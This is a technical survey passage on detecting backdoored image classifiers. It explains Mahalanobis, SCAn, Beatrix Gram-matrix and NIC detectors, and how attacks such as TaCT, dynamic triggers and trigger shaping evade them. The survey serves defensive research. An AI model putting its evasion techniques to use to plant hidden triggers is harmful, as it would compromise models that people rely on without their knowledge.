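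Ma and colleagues tested the distance on the related task of identifying which class a backdoor targets after many inputs have arrived. Their method, Beatrix, compares the flagged and unflagged inputs of each class using a test that doesn't assume normality. When they replaced that test with a Mahalanobis distance, the share of target classes Beatrix found under a dynamic attack fell from 95.3% to 76.7% on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, they trained one backdoored model for each of the ten classes, and Beatrix found one target class instead of all ten.

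### Estimating a covariance from too few images

Lee and colleagues estimated their covariance matrix from whole training sets. A defender with 30 clean images per class has far less data. For a layer with 512 activations, the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. After subtracting their average, the activations from 30 images vary in at most 29 directions, so the estimate assigns zero variance to at least 483 others. This makes the matrix singular, meaning it has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

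Ignoring the 483 directions would make the formula work, but it would miss any trigger that changed the activations only along them. Giving them a tiny variance instead would make nearly every new input look abnormal, since new clean images also vary in directions the first 30 did not.

Lee and colleagues pool the classes, which provides more data for estimating the covariance. With 30 images per class, the 43 classes of GTSRB leave 1,247 directions after subtracting the class averages, more than enough to invert the covariance matrix. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 leave only 290, so the matrix is still singular. Pooling also assumes that every class varies in the same way. If speed-limit signs vary less than the average class, the shared covariance makes distances too small for inputs that the model classifies as speed limits, including triggered ones.

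An invertible covariance estimate can still be inaccurate. If the 512 activations were independent and normal with a true variance of 1, the GTSRB estimate would contain directions with variances from about 0.13 to 2.7. The squared distances of new images would average about 900, instead of the 512 expected with the true covariance, because dividing by variances that are too small inflates them. The theoretical 95% limit is about 566, so a detector using that limit would flag almost every clean image.

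Shrinkage reduces these errors by mixing the estimate with a simpler matrix:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − λ)Σ + λ v̄ I

Here v̄ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. If v̄ = 1 and λ = 0.1, an estimated variance of 0 along a direction becomes 0.1, and one of 2.7 becomes 2.53. Every direction now has a positive variance, so the inverse exists. With λ = 1, the distance is a rescaled Euclidean distance. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which *Revisiting JBShield* uses, chooses λ from the data.

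The defender can also reduce the number of activations. Lee and colleagues average the grid of numbers in each channel of the intermediate layers, so each channel contributes one number. This loses information about position and can dilute the effect of a small sticker. Principal component analysis, another common choice, keeps the directions in which clean inputs vary most. It first removes the directions in which they vary least, where a trigger is easiest to see. In the two-activation example, keeping only the direction with variance 4 would discard the activation that exposed the point (0, 2).

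But keeping every direction can also make triggers harder to detect, even when the covariance is known exactly. Suppose a trigger moves one of 512 independent activations by five standard deviations. This adds 25 to a squared distance that averages 512 for clean inputs and has a standard deviation of 32. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector would catch only about one in five of these inputs. A detector that used only the right activation would catch nearly all of them, but the defender doesn't know which one that is.

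### Robust covariance and whitening in SPECTRE

Poisoned samples in the data used to estimate the covariance cause a different problem. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses it for training sets. It removes poisoned samples before the final model is trained, so it isn't a runtime detector, but it corrects for unequal variances in the same way as the Mahalanobis distance.

It builds on the spectral method of Tran and colleagues, which scores samples along the direction with the most variance. That method fails if clean samples vary more in some other direction than the whole class does in the direction that separates poisoned samples from clean ones. In the earlier example, the two activations have variances of 4 and 0.25. If 5% of the class is poisoned, with the same variances but an average of (0, 2), the variance of the second activation rises from 0.25 to 0.44. The first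 still has a variance of 4, so the method scores samples along the first activation, where the poisoned and clean samples have the same average.

SPECTRE first estimates the average and covariance of the clean samples with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a small share of bad samples. It then whitens the activations, rescaling and rotating them so that clean samples would have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the first activation now has a variance of 1 and the second 0.44/0.25 = 1.76, so the poisoned direction has the most variance. The Euclidean distance between two whitened points is the Mahalanobis distance between the original points.

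The robust estimate is essential because ordinary whitening would rescale the second activation using its full variance of 0.44, which includes the poison, and both activations would end up with a variance of 1. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the general point that non-robust whitening leaves all directions with about the same variance, so the direction with the most variance is effectively random.

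Hayase and colleagues claim that SPECTRE removes the backdoor completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, including cases where earlier methods could not detect the poisoned samples. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) independently tested SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets that an algorithm had condensed from larger ones. SPECTRE detected the poisoned samples among images of house numbers, but could not separate them from clean ones on CIFAR-10. Condensed images are unusual training data, so the result may not apply to ordinary training sets.

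### TaCT, a source-specific attack

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied source-specific triggers in *Demon in the Variant*. They first found that ordinary poisoning tends to create a trigger that also works on classes the attacker did not poison. They added a trigger to 200 GTSRB images from a single class, about 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The trigger then sent 54.6% of images from all classes to the target class. When they poisoned 2,000 images from ten classes, it sent 95.8%. The yellow square that Gu and colleagues pasted on stop signs may therefore have worked on some other signs too.

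To make a trigger source-specific, Tang and colleagues also put it on images from other classes and left their labels correct. They call this a targeted contamination attack (TaCT). In the traffic-sign example, the attacker would add warning signs that carry the yellow square but are still labeled "warning". Because the square alone no longer predicts "speed limit", the model has to learn that the square changes the answer only on a stop sign. The activations of a triggered input therefore depend on both the square and the sign beneath it.

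Very few correctly labelled trigger samples were enough to largely confine the attack to the source class. When poisoned samples made up 2% of the GTSRB training set and correctly labelled trigger samples another 0.1%, the attack worked on 97.0% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. Raising the share of correctly labelled trigger samples to 1% changed these figures to 98.0% and 4.7%.

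Under TaCT, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class overlapped in two-dimensional plots of the activations, which made activation clustering less accurate. When Tang and colleagues set it to detect 95% of target classes, its false positive rate on GTSRB rose from 0% under the ordinary attack to 77.5% under TaCT. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 21.1%. But the overlap may depend on how the victim trains the model. Qi and colleagues found that the two groups stayed clearly separate under TaCT when they trained with standard data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images.

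### How SCAn splits a class in two

Tang and colleagues built SCAn, short for Statistical Contamination Analyzer, to detect TaCT. It assumes that the activations of an image are the sum of an identity, which is the same for every image in a class, and a variation:

r = μ_c + e

In traffic-sign images, the identity would be the type of sign, and the variation would include lighting and viewing angle. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same normal distribution in every class, so it can estimate that distribution from all the clean classes. If the target class also contains triggered stop signs, it has two identities instead of one.

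1. SCAn estimates the covariance S of the variation from clean images of all classes. It uses an iterative method called expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating the identities and variations and updating their covariances.
2. For each class, it assigns the images to two groups at random and estimates an average for each group.
3. It reassigns every image to the group whose average is nearer in Mahalanobis distance, using S for both groups, and recalculates the averages. It repeats this until the groups stop changing.
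4. It tests whether two averages describe the class much better than one does. The test statistic adds up, over all images, how much the squared Mahalanobis distance drops when SCAn replaces the class average μ_c with the average μ_g of the image's own group:

   J = Σ [(r − μ_c)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_c) − (r − μ_g)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_g)]

5. It compares J across classes. Splitting any class reduces the distances somewhat, so SCAn looks for a class whose J is far above the others. It subtracts the median J and divides by a robust measure of spread, and reports the class as infected if the result is greater than e², or about 7.39.

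The fourth step is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under two models. Ma and colleagues show that, for a correct split into n₁ clean and n₂ triggered images, J is approximately

J ≈ (n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) · (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀS⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the group averages, multiplied by a weight that depends on the group sizes. A large distance has little effect on J if one group contains only a few images.

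In online mode, SCAn adds each incoming image to its predicted class and splits that class again. It flags the image if J for the class is above the threshold and the image falls into the group with fewer known clean images. The first triggered images are hard to detect because the distance between the groups gets little weight when one group is very small. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 clean images for GTSRB, about 23 per class, so the weight is 23 × 1/24, or 0.96, when the first triggered image arrives. After 50 triggered images it is 23 × 50/73, or 15.8, so the same distance counts about 16 times as much. This fits their estimate that SCAn becomes reliable only after about 50 triggered images.

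Once it has enough triggered images, SCAn can be very accurate. Tang and colleagues tested it on 4,000 images, half of them triggered. Against the TaCT attack, at a true positive rate of 95%, its false positive rate was 0.32% on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.4% and 21.6% for STRIP. Ma and colleagues later got weaker results from SCAn, especially against dynamic triggers.

The assumption that all classes vary alike is only approximately true. On MegaFace, a collection of face photographs, Tang and colleagues noticed that classes with both baby and adult pictures of the same person had higher scores than other clean classes, though still well below the infected ones. The baby and adult faces are in effect two identities under one label, which can resemble poisoning in SCAn's analysis.

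The comparison in the last step also assumes that most classes are clean. With a clean set 1% the size of the training set, SCAn began to miss target classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. When the clean set was increased to 18%, SCAn could handle attacks on 21 of the 43 GTSRB classes. Attacking more than half the classes defeats the comparison but also weakens the backdoor. On ImageNet, a large set of object photographs, this reduced the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

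Tang and colleagues also tried to find a trigger that SCAn would miss. They trained a model with TaCT, measured the target class's score, adjusted the trigger to lower that score, and repeated the process. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two GPUs, the score had not fallen meaningfully. This is only modest evidence of robustness because it comes from one search method on one dataset.

### Are the activations normally distributed?

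SCAn assumes normal distributions throughout, as does the chi-square limit for the Mahalanobis distance. Ma and colleagues used the Shapiro–Wilk test to check this assumption in a model with a dynamic backdoor. The test compares the sorted values of a sample with those expected from a normal distribution. At the 95% confidence level, it rejected normality for about 60% of the features, compared with the about 5% expected if all the features were normal.

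This isn't surprising, because many networks replace negative activations with zero, and an activation that is exactly zero for a large share of images can't be normal. But the test doesn't measure how much a departure from normality matters. With enough data it rejects distributions that are very close to normal, and with little data it can miss large departures. It is also applied to one feature at a time, so even if every feature had passed, their joint distribution might not have been normal.

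The theoretical threshold is unreliable if the activations are not normally distributed. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of clean inputs equals the number of activations for any distribution, if the mean and covariance are correct. But the share of inputs far above that average depends on the distribution. With two activations, a threshold of 5.99 gives 5% false positives if they are jointly normal. Without that assumption, the only guarantee is that the rate is at most 2/5.99, or about 33%. To guarantee 5% for every distribution, the defender would have to raise the threshold to 40, and the detector would then miss the point (0, 2), whose squared distance is 16.

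Setting the threshold at a percentile of clean images' scores, as Beatrix does, avoids this problem if those images weren't used to estimate the average and covariance. If future clean inputs resemble them, about 5% will score above the 95th percentile, whether or not the activations are normally distributed. The detector can then work well as long as most triggered inputs are farther from the class average than most clean ones. The activations in Lee and colleagues' networks were probably not normally distributed either, yet their detector caught most out-of-distribution inputs.

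Distance from the average is misleading for some distributions, and a better threshold can't fix that. Suppose an activation is close to −5 for speed-limit signs photographed at night and close to 5 for those photographed during the day. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 5. A triggered stop sign with an activation of 0 is unlike any clean speed-limit sign, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible score.

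A Mahalanobis detector models only clean inputs. SCAn also models triggered inputs, so it depends more heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that triggered and clean inputs have different averages but the same covariance. Ma and colleagues argue that dynamic triggers violate both assumptions, because the averages move closer together and the covariances differ. If triggered inputs had the same average as clean ones but twice the standard deviation in every direction, their squared Mahalanobis distances would be four times as large on average, and a Mahalanobis detector could still catch many of them.

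## Correlations between channels: Gram matrices and Beatrix

The covariance matrix in a Mahalanobis detector describes how activations vary across clean images. A Gram matrix is computed from a single image and measures how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same places in that image.

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. For a clean speed-limit sign, both channels respond only at the first position, so each has values (1, 0). For a stop sign with the trigger, a yellow square, the first channel is still (1, 0) but the second is (0, 1). Each channel averages ½ in both pictures, so a detector that used only channel averages would find no difference. The Gram matrix entry for the two channels is the sum of their products at each position, which is 1·1 + 0·0 = 1 for the clean sign and 1·0 + 0·1 = 0 for the triggered one.

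In general, if v has one row per channel and one column per position, the matrix is

G = vvᵀ, with entries Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ vᵢₖvⱼₖ

The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix G measure how strongly each channel responds, and the off-diagonal entries measure how strongly two channels respond together. Shuffling the positions in the same way for every channel leaves G unchanged, so G contains no information about where in the image the channels respond.

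### Gram matrices for out-of-distribution inputs

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, used these matrices to find inputs unlike the training data. If a network labels a picture "dog" but its channels respond together in ways they never did for dogs in training, the label doesn't fit the activity that led to it. The detector works as follows:

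1. It computes Gram matrices at every layer of the network.
2. For each class, it records the smallest and largest value of every entry over all training images that the network assigns to the class.
3. For a new input, it measures how far each entry lies outside the range for the predicted class, as a fraction of the bound: (min − value)/|min| or (value − max)/|max|.
4. It adds up these excesses within each layer, divides by the layer's average for clean validation images, and sums over the layers.

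Sastry and Oore also introduced higher-order Gram matrices, which give more weight to strong activations:

Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

Here vᵖ is v with each activation raised to the power p, and the root is applied to each entry of the product. Suppose one channel has the values (1, 1, 1, 1) over four positions and another has (2, 0, 0, 0). Their diagonal entries are both 4 at order 1, 2 and 4 at order 2, and about 1.41 and 4 at order 4. A small sticker that strongly activates a channel in one corner of the image could therefore produce a diagonal entry that is ordinary at order 1 but unusual at order 4.

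The detector, using Gram matrices of orders 1 to 10 from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, caught 97.6% of house-number images at a false positive rate of 5%. The Mahalanobis detector caught 87.8% in the same comparison, although Lee and colleagues had reported 96.4% for these two datasets. Sastry and Oore report that, across 24 combinations of network and datasets, their method was best in 15, tied for best in six and second in three.

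The detector performed poorly when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, as CIFAR-100 images do for a network trained on CIFAR-10. It may therefore also struggle with backdoor triggers, because a stop sign with a small sticker looks much like an ordinary stop sign. But a triggered input also has a prediction that conflicts with most of the picture, and the method measures this kind of conflict.

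### What Beatrix changed

Ma and colleagues adapted the method for defenders who have few clean images and can't be sure that all of them are clean. The smallest and largest values are unreliable under these conditions. For example, if an entry lies between 0.9 and 1.1 for every clean speed-limit sign, a single poisoned image with the value 0 stretches the range to 0 to 1.1, and the detector then accepts a value of 0 from any input.

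Beatrix uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. The MAD is the median of the distances between the values and their own median. For the values 0.97, 0.98, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05, the median is 1.00, the distances are 0.03, 0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.05, and the MAD is 0.02. Replacing 1.05 with 0 lowers the median to 0.98 and leaves the MAD at 0.02, but raises the standard deviation from about 0.03 to 0.40.

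| | Sastry and Oore | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | All | One |
| Orders | 1 to 10 | 1 to 9 in the first tests, then 1 to 4 |
| Clean data | Whole training set | 30 images per class |
| Normal range of an entry | Smallest to largest value | Median ± 10 MAD |
| Score | Sum over layers, each scaled by its clean average | Average over all entries |

Beatrix treats each entry of the Gram matrix separately and never inverts a covariance matrix. Ma and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the Gram matrix already contains the relations between channels. Treating entries separately also avoids the problem that made the Mahalanobis distance undefined with 30 images and 512 activations, since 30 values are enough to estimate a rough median and MAD for one entry.

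### The algorithm

Before deploying the model, the defender chooses a layer and prepares a summary of the clean images. The method works on any layer with channels. In BackdoorBench's public re-implementation, *detection_pretrain.beatrix*, the user has to specify the layer.

1. For each clean image, compute G¹, G², …, Gᴾ from the layer's activations.
2. Each matrix is symmetric, so keep only the diagonal and the entries above it. A layer with n channels gives n(n + 1)/2 numbers per order. Join them into one list s with N = n(n + 1)P/2 entries.
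3. For each class, compute the median s̃ⱼ and the MAD of every entry j over the clean images of that class.
4. Set the normal interval of the entry to

   minⱼ = s̃ⱼ − 10·MADⱼ and maxⱼ = s̃ⱼ + 10·MADⱼ

When an input arrives, Beatrix computes its list s in the same way and compares each entry with the interval for the predicted class:

- δⱼ = 0 if sⱼ lies inside the interval
- δⱼ = (minⱼ − sⱼ)/minⱼ if sⱼ is too low
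- δⱼ = (sⱼ − maxⱼ)/maxⱼ if sⱼ is too high

The score is the average of these excesses, δ = (1/N) Σⱼ δⱼ, and the detector raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

In the two-channel example, using only order 1 gives each image three entries: the first channel with itself, the first with the second, and the second with itself. The clean sign gives (1, 1, 1) and the triggered sign gives (1, 0, 1). If every entry has a median of 1 and a MAD of 0.02, every interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The clean sign scores 0. For the triggered sign, the middle entry contributes (0.8 − 0)/0.8 = 1 and the other two contribute nothing, so the score is 1/3. Higher orders would give the same scores, because powers and roots leave 0 and 1 unchanged.

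To set the threshold, Ma and colleagues repeatedly hold out a random part of the clean images, compute the intervals from the rest, and score the held-out images. The threshold is a percentile of these scores, so no image is scored against intervals that were computed using it.

For normally distributed values, an interval of ten MADs extends 6.7 standard deviations on either side, so values from clean images would almost never fall outside it. Real Gram entries probably have more outliers than a normal distribution, and a wide layer has hundreds of thousands of entries. With a narrower interval, small excesses in many entries of a clean image could add up to more than the effect of a trigger.

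### Differences that class averages miss

SCAn relies on a difference in average activations. The Gram matrix can also respond to a difference in covariance. For a list of activations x with average μ and covariance S,

E[xxᵀ] = μμᵀ + S

where E is the expected value. Ma and colleagues conclude that the expected Gram features of clean and triggered inputs differ by

μ₁μ₁ᵀ − μ₂μ₂ᵀ + S₁ − S₂

Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1 on both clean and triggered inputs, but their correlation is 0.9 on clean inputs and −0.9 on triggered ones. The pair's expected Gram matrix entry equals this correlation, so it differs between the groups even though the averages are identical.

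Changes in the mean and variance can also cancel. An activation with mean 1 and variance 1 has the same expected square as one with mean 0 and variance 2, so order 1 doesn't distinguish them on average. Order 2 uses the fourth power, which has an expected value of 10 for the first and 12 for the second if both are normal. This is one reason to include several orders.

All this concerns averages over many inputs, but a detector has to classify each input separately. Two groups of inputs can have different expected Gram features even when the distributions of those features overlap almost completely. The Gram matrix is also computed from the activations, so it can't add information to them. At best, it turns a complicated difference between the groups into one that can be detected by checking whether each feature falls within a simple range.

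This seems to happen on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues plotted the activations of inputs assigned to the target class along their two main directions of variation. Under a dynamic backdoor, clean and triggered inputs were mixed, but the two groups separated when they plotted the Gram features of the same inputs. The plots cover one attack and one target class, so the tests on larger numbers of inputs are better evidence.

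### Tests on single inputs

Ma and colleagues tested the online detectors on 4,000 inputs for each of GTSRB and CIFAR-10, half of them triggered. They compared Beatrix with SCAn, STRIP and SentiNet. SentiNet looks for the connected region of the picture that most influences the prediction, pastes it on to clean images and checks whether the model's predictions for those images change. The table gives the F1 scores.

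| Detector | Dynamic, GTSRB | Dynamic, CIFAR-10 | Universal, GTSRB | Universal, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 99.8% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| SCAn | 75.3% | 33.0% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| STRIP | 29.7% | 28.3% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| SentiNet | 0% | 0% | 93.8% | 93.5% |

All four detectors work well against universal triggers, and Beatrix leads by about four to seven points. The other three do much worse against dynamic triggers. SentiNet caught none of these triggers, which fits its design, because a dynamic trigger spreads over separate parts of the image and has no effect on other images.

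Beatrix's advantage is clearer in the false positive rates, which follow from the paper's recall and precision. Against dynamic triggers, Beatrix flagged about 0.2% of clean inputs on GTSRB and 4.8% on CIFAR-10. STRIP flagged about 32% of clean inputs on GTSRB but only 23% of triggered ones, which is worse than flagging inputs at random. SCAn was also worse than random on CIFAR-10, where it flagged about 45% of clean inputs and 28.6% of triggered ones.

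These rates also show that the F1 scores compare detectors at different thresholds. STRIP's false positive rate on GTSRB was about 2% in the test with universal triggers. A defender would normally set STRIP's threshold on clean images, so there is no obvious reason for a different type of trigger to raise the false positive rate sixteenfold. Different thresholds might have improved the F1 scores of STRIP and SCAn, but probably not enough to close a gap of more than 60 points on CIFAR-10.

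Beatrix did as well on a different kind of input-dependent trigger. In the invisible sample-specific backdoor attack (ISSBA), a network hides a short text string in each picture as faint noise. On 2,000 images from a subset of ImageNet, half of them triggered, Beatrix had an F1 of 98.7%, compared with 58.0% for SCAn and 24.6% for STRIP.

Some other triggers were harder:

- Against WaNet's image warping on CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 89.9% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%, with an AUROC of 0.979.
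- In a composite attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects. A picture that mixes an aeroplane and a car goes to the class "bird". Beatrix caught 92.1% at the same false positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.969.

In both cases the trigger adds no foreign pattern like a yellow square, which may be why about one in ten triggered inputs went undetected. By contrast, when Ma and colleagues tested two image encoders backdoored with the BadEncoder attack, Beatrix caught at least 99.8% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 1%. An image encoder turns pictures into features for other models to use, and BadEncoder trains it to give triggered inputs features similar to those of the target class. The result suggests that similar features can still have unusual correlations.

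Replacing the median and MAD with the mean and variance lowered online F1 against dynamic triggers from 99.8% to 96.6% on GTSRB and from 97.2% to 86.0% on CIFAR-10. The drop on CIFAR-10 came mostly from false alarms, as the share of clean inputs flagged rose from 4.8% to about 25%. But the formulas in the paper use the variance instead of the standard deviation, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. For a normally distributed entry with a MAD of 0.02, the variance is about 0.0009, so ten variances give an interval of ±0.009, while ten MADs give ±0.2. The extra false alarms may come from this narrower interval rather than from lower robustness to outliers.

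This experiment kept the Gram matrix and changed only the ranges, so it does not show how much of Beatrix's advantage over SCAn comes from correlations between channels and how much from robust ranges for single features. Sastry and Oore studied part of this question for out-of-distribution inputs by testing the diagonal and off-diagonal entries separately. The complete matrix was generally more reliable than either part.

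### Finding the target class offline

After many inputs have arrived, Beatrix can also test whether a class is the target of a backdoor. It divides the inputs assigned to the class into those it flagged and those it didn't, and measures how different the two groups are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This statistic compares points by a similarity that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

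k(x, x′) = exp(−β‖x − x′‖²)

Let A be the average similarity within the flagged group, B the average within the other group and C the average between the groups. Then

MMD² = A + B − 2C

If both groups come from the same distribution, A, B and C are about equal and the result is close to 0. If the groups lie far apart, C is small and the result is large. Beatrix uses a regularized version that subtracts a share of A and a share of B, because this works better when the groups are small or very unequal in size:

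R = (1 − λ₁)A + (1 − λ₂)B − 2C

Even in a clean class the groups differ somewhat, since Beatrix formed them by picking out unusual inputs. It therefore compares R across classes, in much the same way as SCAn compares its own statistic:

R* = |R − median of R| / (1.4826 · MAD of R)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation for normally distributed values. Beatrix reports a class as infected if R* reaches SCAn's limit of about 7.39. If the median of R is 0.10 and its MAD is 0.01, a class with R = 0.50 has an R* of about 27, so Beatrix reports it as infected.

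Ma and colleagues tested this on 43 GTSRB models with dynamic backdoors, one for each possible target class. Each model had one infected class and 42 clean ones. Beatrix found 41 of the 43 infected classes and wrongly flagged six of the 1,806 clean ones, which gives a recall of 95.3%, a precision of 87.2% and an F1 of 91.1%. The paper's abstract gives this F1 as the headline result and compares it with 36.9% for the state of the art. Both figures are for detecting infected classes, while the F1 of 99.8% is for detecting single inputs.

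The 36.9% is SCAn's result. In the same paper, MNTD, which trains a separate classifier to recognise backdoored models, reached 69.4% on GTSRB. That score isn't directly comparable with SCAn's or Beatrix's, because MNTD judges whole models and Ma and colleagues tested it on 100 clean and 100 backdoored ones. Against universal triggers, SCAn did almost as well as Beatrix offline, scoring 96.2% to Beatrix's 96.8%.

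Like SCAn's comparison, the index fails if most classes are infected. An attacker can arrange this with a trigger that makes the model assign inputs from each class to the next one. Ma and colleagues found that under such an attack most values of R were much larger than those of clean classes in models with a single target class, and they conclude that Beatrix still detects the attack. But a defender with only one model would need another way to learn what values of R are normal.

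Independent work has mostly used Beatrix for purposes other than checking live inputs. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, classes it as a method for screening training data. *SCR* (2026) likewise uses Beatrix and a variant called SAM-Beatrix as baselines for finding poisoned samples. Two attack papers tested the offline index:

- In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker adds camouflage samples to the training data to conceal the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 the index was 31.76 with the least camouflage, and it fell as the amount increased.
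- *CatBack* (2025) reports that the index did not reveal a universal backdoor in models for tabular data. A row of a table has no picture positions to sum over, so the Gram matrix may have less to offer there.

### Number of orders and running time

Each additional order takes more computing time. Ma and colleagues varied P from 1 to 9 and measured the false positive rate at fixed true positive rates. The false positive rate stopped improving at about P = 4, so they used orders 1 to 4 in their later tests. They argue that out-of-distribution detection needs higher orders, citing Sastry and Oore, who used orders up to 10. Sastry and Oore also found higher orders more useful, but their results varied above order 4 and eventually levelled off, so the two tasks may differ less than Ma and colleagues suggest.

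Beatrix, with P = 4, took 35 microseconds per GTSRB image on an RTX 3090 graphics card. STRIP, the fastest of the other detectors, took 0.04 seconds, and SentiNet took 0.11 seconds. Taken at face value, these timings make Beatrix more than a thousand times faster than STRIP.

The 35 microseconds almost certainly exclude the forward pass that computes the activations. The paper describes the activations as something the user obtains anyway when running the model. The measured times also support this reading. They rise from 8.9 microseconds at P = 1 to 78.5 at P = 9, or 8.7 per additional order. Extrapolating to P = 0 leaves only about 0.2 microseconds for everything else, far too little for a pass through an 18-layer network.

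The 35 microseconds for Beatrix is the extra time per input, excluding the pass through the network that produces the prediction. This is a reasonable thing to measure for a defender who runs the model on every input anyway. Beatrix reuses the activations from that pass, while STRIP needs additional passes for its blended pictures, so Beatrix should still be much faster in practice. The figure is an average over 1,000 inputs, and a single picture that arrives alone may take longer if the test processed pictures in batches.

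### Bounds near zero

Beatrix divides each excess by the bound that the entry crosses, so an entry whose bound is close to zero can outweigh many others. Suppose two channels are rarely active together on clean speed-limit signs, and their entry has a median of 0.001, a MAD of 0.0001 and an upper bound of 0.002. If the entry is 0.5 for a new input, it contributes (0.5 − 0.002)/0.002 = 249. In a layer without negative activations, an entry that drops to zero contributes at most 1, so this one entry outweighs 248 pairs of channels that stop responding together.

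A large contribution is useful if the trigger activates channels that are inactive on clean inputs, as the yellow square did in Gu and colleagues' network. But a clean sign with a rare feature, such as an unusual reflection, can have the same effect and cause a false alarm. If two channels are inactive together in more than half of the clean images, the median and the MAD are both 0, so both bounds are 0 and the formula divides by zero. An implementation has to add a small constant or leave out such entries, and this choice can affect the scores considerably.

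The lower bound is negative if the MAD is more than a tenth of the median. Entries computed from non-negative activations can't fall below a negative bound, so the detector misses any decrease. In the example with two channels, a MAD of 0.11 instead of 0.02 would widen the interval to −0.1 to 2.1, and the triggered sign would score 0.

In layers with negative activations, entries can fall below a negative bound. Sastry and Oore divide the excess by the absolute value of the bound, but Ma and colleagues' printed formula divides by the bound itself. Taken literally, this formula makes the excess negative, which lowers the score of an abnormal input.

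Changes inside the interval add nothing to the score, so a trigger that moved every entry by nine MADs would score 0, although a detector that added up small deviations would catch it easily. An attacker who controls training can exploit this by making the Gram features of triggered inputs more like those of clean inputs, though doing this strongly also makes the model less accurate.

### Quadratic growth with the number of channels

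The number of entries in a Gram matrix grows with the square of the number of channels. With Gram matrices of four orders, a layer with 64 channels gives 8,320 features per image, one with 512 gives 525,312, and one with 2,048 gives about 8.4 million. The defender must store two bounds per feature for every class, which comes to about 1.7 billion numbers for 2,048 channels and 100 classes.

A trigger also affects the score less in a wide layer. In the layer with two channels, one abnormal pair raised the score to 1/3. With 512 channels, the same change in one pair raises it by about 0.000008 if it appears at all four orders. A trigger that alters one whole channel changes 512 of the 131,328 entries per order, or 0.4%. Beatrix therefore depends on triggers disturbing many pairs of channels or strongly activating pairs whose upper bound is near zero. Its good results suggest that the triggers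 in the tests usually did one or the other.

Sastry and Oore avoid most of the growth by adding up each row of the Gram matrix and checking only the sums. A layer with 2,048 channels then needs 2,048 numbers per order instead of 2.1 million, and their results changed by less than 0.5%. In the example with two channels, both row sums fall from 2 to 1, so the trigger remains visible. But changes that cancel out don't show up in a row sum, for instance when a channel responds more often with one channel and less often with another. This made little difference for out-of-distribution images, which tend to disturb many entries at once, but it could matter more for a small trigger.

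## Nearest neighbours from layer to layer: Topological Evolution Dynamics

The early layers of a network respond mainly to edges, colours and simple shapes, so a stop sign with a yellow square produces much the same activations there as any other stop sign. By the last layer, its activations must be close enough to those of speed-limit signs for the model to predict "speed limit". Somewhere in between, they have to move from one class to the other, which the activations of a clean speed-limit sign don't do.

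A detector that reads only one layer can't detect the move. It fails if triggered inputs look normal in that layer, whatever happens in the others. The detectors of Lee and colleagues and of Sastry and Oore read many layers, but they compute a separate score for each layer and add up the scores, without measuring how the activations in one layer lead to those in the next.

### NIC and the step between two layers

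*NIC* (Neural-network Invariant Checking; Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) modelled this step directly. This group is different from the developers of Beatrix, whose first author is also called Ma. NIC targets adversarial examples in general, but its tests include a backdoor called the Trojan attack. The attacker uses a trained network to design a patch, then retrains a limited number of neurons so that the patch makes the network predict the target class.

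NIC trains two kinds of model on clean inputs. Value models describe the activations within a single layer, and provenance models describe how activity in one layer leads to activity in the next. Each is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around clean examples and estimates how likely a new example is to belong inside it.

Modelling all the activations of two layers together would be impractical, since a single layer in one of the tested networks has 802,816 of them. NIC therefore reduces each layer to a list of class probabilities:

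1. It cuts the network off after each layer, keeps the weights fixed, and trains a new final step that predicts the class from that layer's activations.
2. It runs clean inputs through these shortened classifiers and records their class probabilities.
3. For each pair of consecutive layers, it joins the two lists of probabilities and fits a one-class model to the result.
4. When a new input arrives, another one-class model combines the outputs of all the value and provenance models and decides whether to raise an alarm.

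A face-recognition model with 2,622 identities shows what the provenance models detect. The trigger made the model identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley. When a picture of Mark Pellegrino carried the trigger, the shortened classifier at layer 17 gave Pellegrino a probability of 87%, but the one at layer 18 gave Buckley 93%. For a typical clean picture of Pellegrino, the same two classifiers gave him 89% and 90%.

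NIC caught every triggered input on this model and on two handwritten-digit models, with false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.7%. The provenance models alone also caught every triggered input. The value models alone covered all the layers but caught only 76% and 72% on the digit models and 46% on the face model. Against this attack on the face model, adding the value models to the provenance models raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 2.4% and caught no additional triggered inputs.

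Ma, Liu and colleagues used 100 triggered inputs per model, so a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 97%. The Trojan attack is also a favourable test for NIC, because the attacker changes the network at specific layers and the prediction switches abruptly there. Ordinary poisoning affects the training of every layer and could spread the change over several small steps that each look less unusual.

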